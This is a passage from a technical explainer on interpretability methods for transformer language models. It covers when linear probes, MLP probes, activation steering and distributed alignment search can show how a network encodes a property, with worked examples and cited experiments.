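| Component | What it computes from normalized activations | Matching probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding, which gives each possible next token a score | Weighted sums | Linear |
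| Attention, when copying information between tokens | Weighted sums | Linear |
| Attention, when choosing which tokens to copy from | Products of entries from two tokens' activations | Bilinear |
| MLP | Nonlinear functions of weighted sums | MLP with one hidden layer |

The last row is a problem for the downstream-reader argument, because a transformer's own MLPs have essentially the same form as an MLP probe. In the earlier example, the network's next MLP could therefore compute the XOR of tense and number in one step from an activation on which every linear probe fails. Attention scores can similarly depend on whether a verb and its subject match in number, even if no activation contains a linearly readable feature for agreement. Linear probes match only some of the components that read activations, so information can be available in one step without being linearly decodable.

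Normalization complicates even the linear cases. A common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σ(h), rescales each entry and adds a constant vector β. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, work out what this does to a feature that the network encodes with strength α along a direction v:

LN(h) = (α / σ(h)) × ṽ + other features + β

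The new direction ṽ is the same for every input. If all entries of v are equal, subtracting the average removes the direction entirely. But the feature's strength now depends on σ(h), which depends on the rest of the activation. If two texts encode a year with the same strength but σ(h) is twice as large for one of them, the next component receives half the value for that text.

A numerical property can therefore be linear in the activations before normalization but not after, or the reverse. An MLP probe on raw activations might beat a linear probe just by learning to divide by σ(h). To find out what the next component can read linearly, a researcher should normalize the activations before fitting the probe.

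### Does the architecture require linear codes?

Saurez and colleagues argue that linear probes work because parts of a transformer communicate through linear maps. They assume that:

- each layer adds its output to the residual stream
- attention's copying step and the unembedding are linear maps
- the same weights apply at every token position.

They call a feature communicable if it has the same value in at least two contexts and a weighted sum of a linear map's outputs recovers some function of that value. They then prove that the part of the activation relevant to a communicable feature lies in the same subspace in every context. For a yes/no feature, that subspace is a single direction.

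The theorem can't explain why properties become linearly decodable, because its definition of a communicable feature already requires this. The requirement is also easy to meet. In the proof, the weighted sum of the map's outputs is

φ · (W h) = (Wᵀφ) · h

where W is the linear map and φ lists the weights on its outputs. The unembedding has far more outputs than the activation has entries. If its table of weights has full rank, some φ produces any probe weights a researcher might choose. "Decodable through the unembedding" then means only that a linear probe works at the last layer. Latitude could meet this requirement even if the network represented only countries.

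The argument is more persuasive as a claim about what training encourages. If later components need a property and can read it only through a linear map, training should favor encoding it linearly. To test this, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear unembedding with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded.

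Because the output was an MLP, the network didn't need a linear code, as Saurez and colleagues expected. The experiment clearly shows a network using information that a linear probe mostly can't read. But it concerns the last layer of a small network, where a linear output would have guaranteed that a linear probe could read the information. If a linear output layer is 95% accurate, a linear probe with the same weights is too.

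Earlier theories have a similar limit. Lee and colleagues point out that two influential mathematical accounts of linear representation in language models apply only to the last layer, just before the unembedding. One attributes linear structure to training with softmax and cross-entropy. The theorems therefore don't justify using linear probes on middle layers.

Saurez and colleagues' argument does extend to middle layers, since attention copies information linearly at every layer. They therefore predicted that the word for a class provides the direction for that class. To test this, they compared each attention head's output for a class name, such as "mammal", with its average output for examples that don't contain the name. In Llama 3 8B, the name's output was more similar to the average for its own class than to those for other classes in 97.6% of heads for animals, 91.5% for countries,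 89.6% for emotions and 86.0% for cartoon characters.

They also used the names alone to classify examples. The best head was 84.2% accurate on six classes of animals and 52.4% on six emotions, compared with about 17% for guessing. A typical head would be less accurate, since these figures are for the best of many. But this method uses no labeled examples, so it can't build a property out of other features as a fitted probe can. Its success is therefore better evidence than a fitted probe's that different descriptions of a class share a direction.

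### Shifting activations

To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers can change the activation and see how the output changes. The simplest intervention adds a multiple of a direction v at one layer and lets the network continue:

h′ = h + λv

If v encodes past tense, a larger λ should make past-tense continuations more likely without changing the topic. Lee and colleagues distinguish this version of the linear representation hypothesis from the claim that a linear probe can measure the concept. The two can be related mathematically, but again only at the last layer. In studies of sentiment and toxic language, both probing and steering worked best in the middle layers.

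At the input to the unembedding, the effect of a shift is easy to calculate. The score of token t changes by

λ × (u_t · v)

where u_t is that token's row in the unembedding. With tens of thousands of tokens, almost any v will raise some scores and lower others, including a v that the network never uses. A change in the output is therefore weak evidence by itself. The hypothesis should predict which outputs change, and random directions of the same length should not have the same effect. At earlier layers, the shift passes through nonlinear components, so no such simple formula applies.

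Researchers also have to choose which direction to add. Suppose an activation has two entries:

h = (z + n, n)

where z is +1 for past tense and −1 for present, and n depends on the topic. The probe with weights (1, −1) reads tense perfectly, because it subtracts the topic. But the network writes tense along (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights to h would also lower the second entry, which a later component might treat as a change of topic. If tense and topic are independent, the difference between the average activations of past-tense and present-tense sentences is (2, 0), which is the right direction to add. Poor results from shifting along a probe's weights are thus little evidence that the network has no tense feature.

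An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks tense but no later component reads it, while later components do read the second entry, which is always zero in normal use. A researcher takes a present-tense activation, (−1, 0), and shifts it along the diagonal direction (1, 1) until its component in that direction matches that of a past-tense activation, (1, 0). This produces (0, 1). Because the second entry is no longer zero, the output may change, even though the network doesn't normally use either entry to convey tense. Researchers call such results interpretability illusions, and they disagree about how serious the problem is.

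If the shift changes nothing, the network may not use the property, or it may read the property from another token or from a nonlinear code that the shift left intact. For example, a shift along the linear component of the number helix would leave its circular components unchanged.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

To allow for nonlinear codes, researchers could search for a nonlinear map of the activations and intervene on its outputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this makes a causal test too easy to pass. They studied a method called distributed alignment search, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm:

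1. Choose a variable that the algorithm computes on the way to its answer.
2. Apply an invertible map to the network's activation, and assign some of the resulting entries to the variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, replace these entries for one input with those from the other, and undo the map.
4. Train the map until the network's output matches what the algorithm would output after the same swap.

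The score is the share of held-out swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. The original method's map is essentially a rotation, which is linear.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. They assume that there are at most countably many inputs, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that at every layer some activation produces each possible output. They also assume that the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

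These assumptions let the map act as a kind of lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can determine which inputs a swap involved and move to an activation that produces the required output. Almost every network therefore implements the algorithm if the map is unrestricted. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* makes a similar argument about probes, that almost every network contains the information when there is no limit on the probe.

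A perfect map might exist in theory but be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here "Juana". The algorithm's variable was whether the two names appear in the same order both times. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, yet nonlinear maps could align them with the algorithm. The maps also aligned models of every size perfectly when the weights were random.

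In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most complex map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. A linear map scored close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and its score followed the model's accuracy more closely. Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to favor linear representations, but they can't justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task.

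The nonlinear maps failed one important check, scoring low on test sentences with names that were absent from training. Researchers who use a nonlinear map should therefore test it on new names or other unfamiliar material, and run the same search on an untrained network.

Causal tests must therefore assume some form for the code. Equal probe scores are not enough to justify assuming that it is linear, because the network might rely on a nonlinear code that adds nothing to a probe's score. There is still some reason to start with linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that, as of 2025, researchers knew of no pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear representation plays the role of a variable in an algorithm. The clear counterexamples came from small networks, such as recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols.

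"Linear" has a broader meaning in these causal tests than in the definition of a linear feature, because a rotation can isolate a plane as easily as a single direction. If a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, swapping the activation's component in the circle's plane for that of another day changes which day the activation represents, and this qualifies as a linear representation under the test. No single direction in that plane puts the seven days in order, so a linear probe that predicts the day's number from 1 to 7 would fit poorly. An MLP probe could do much better on the same plane.
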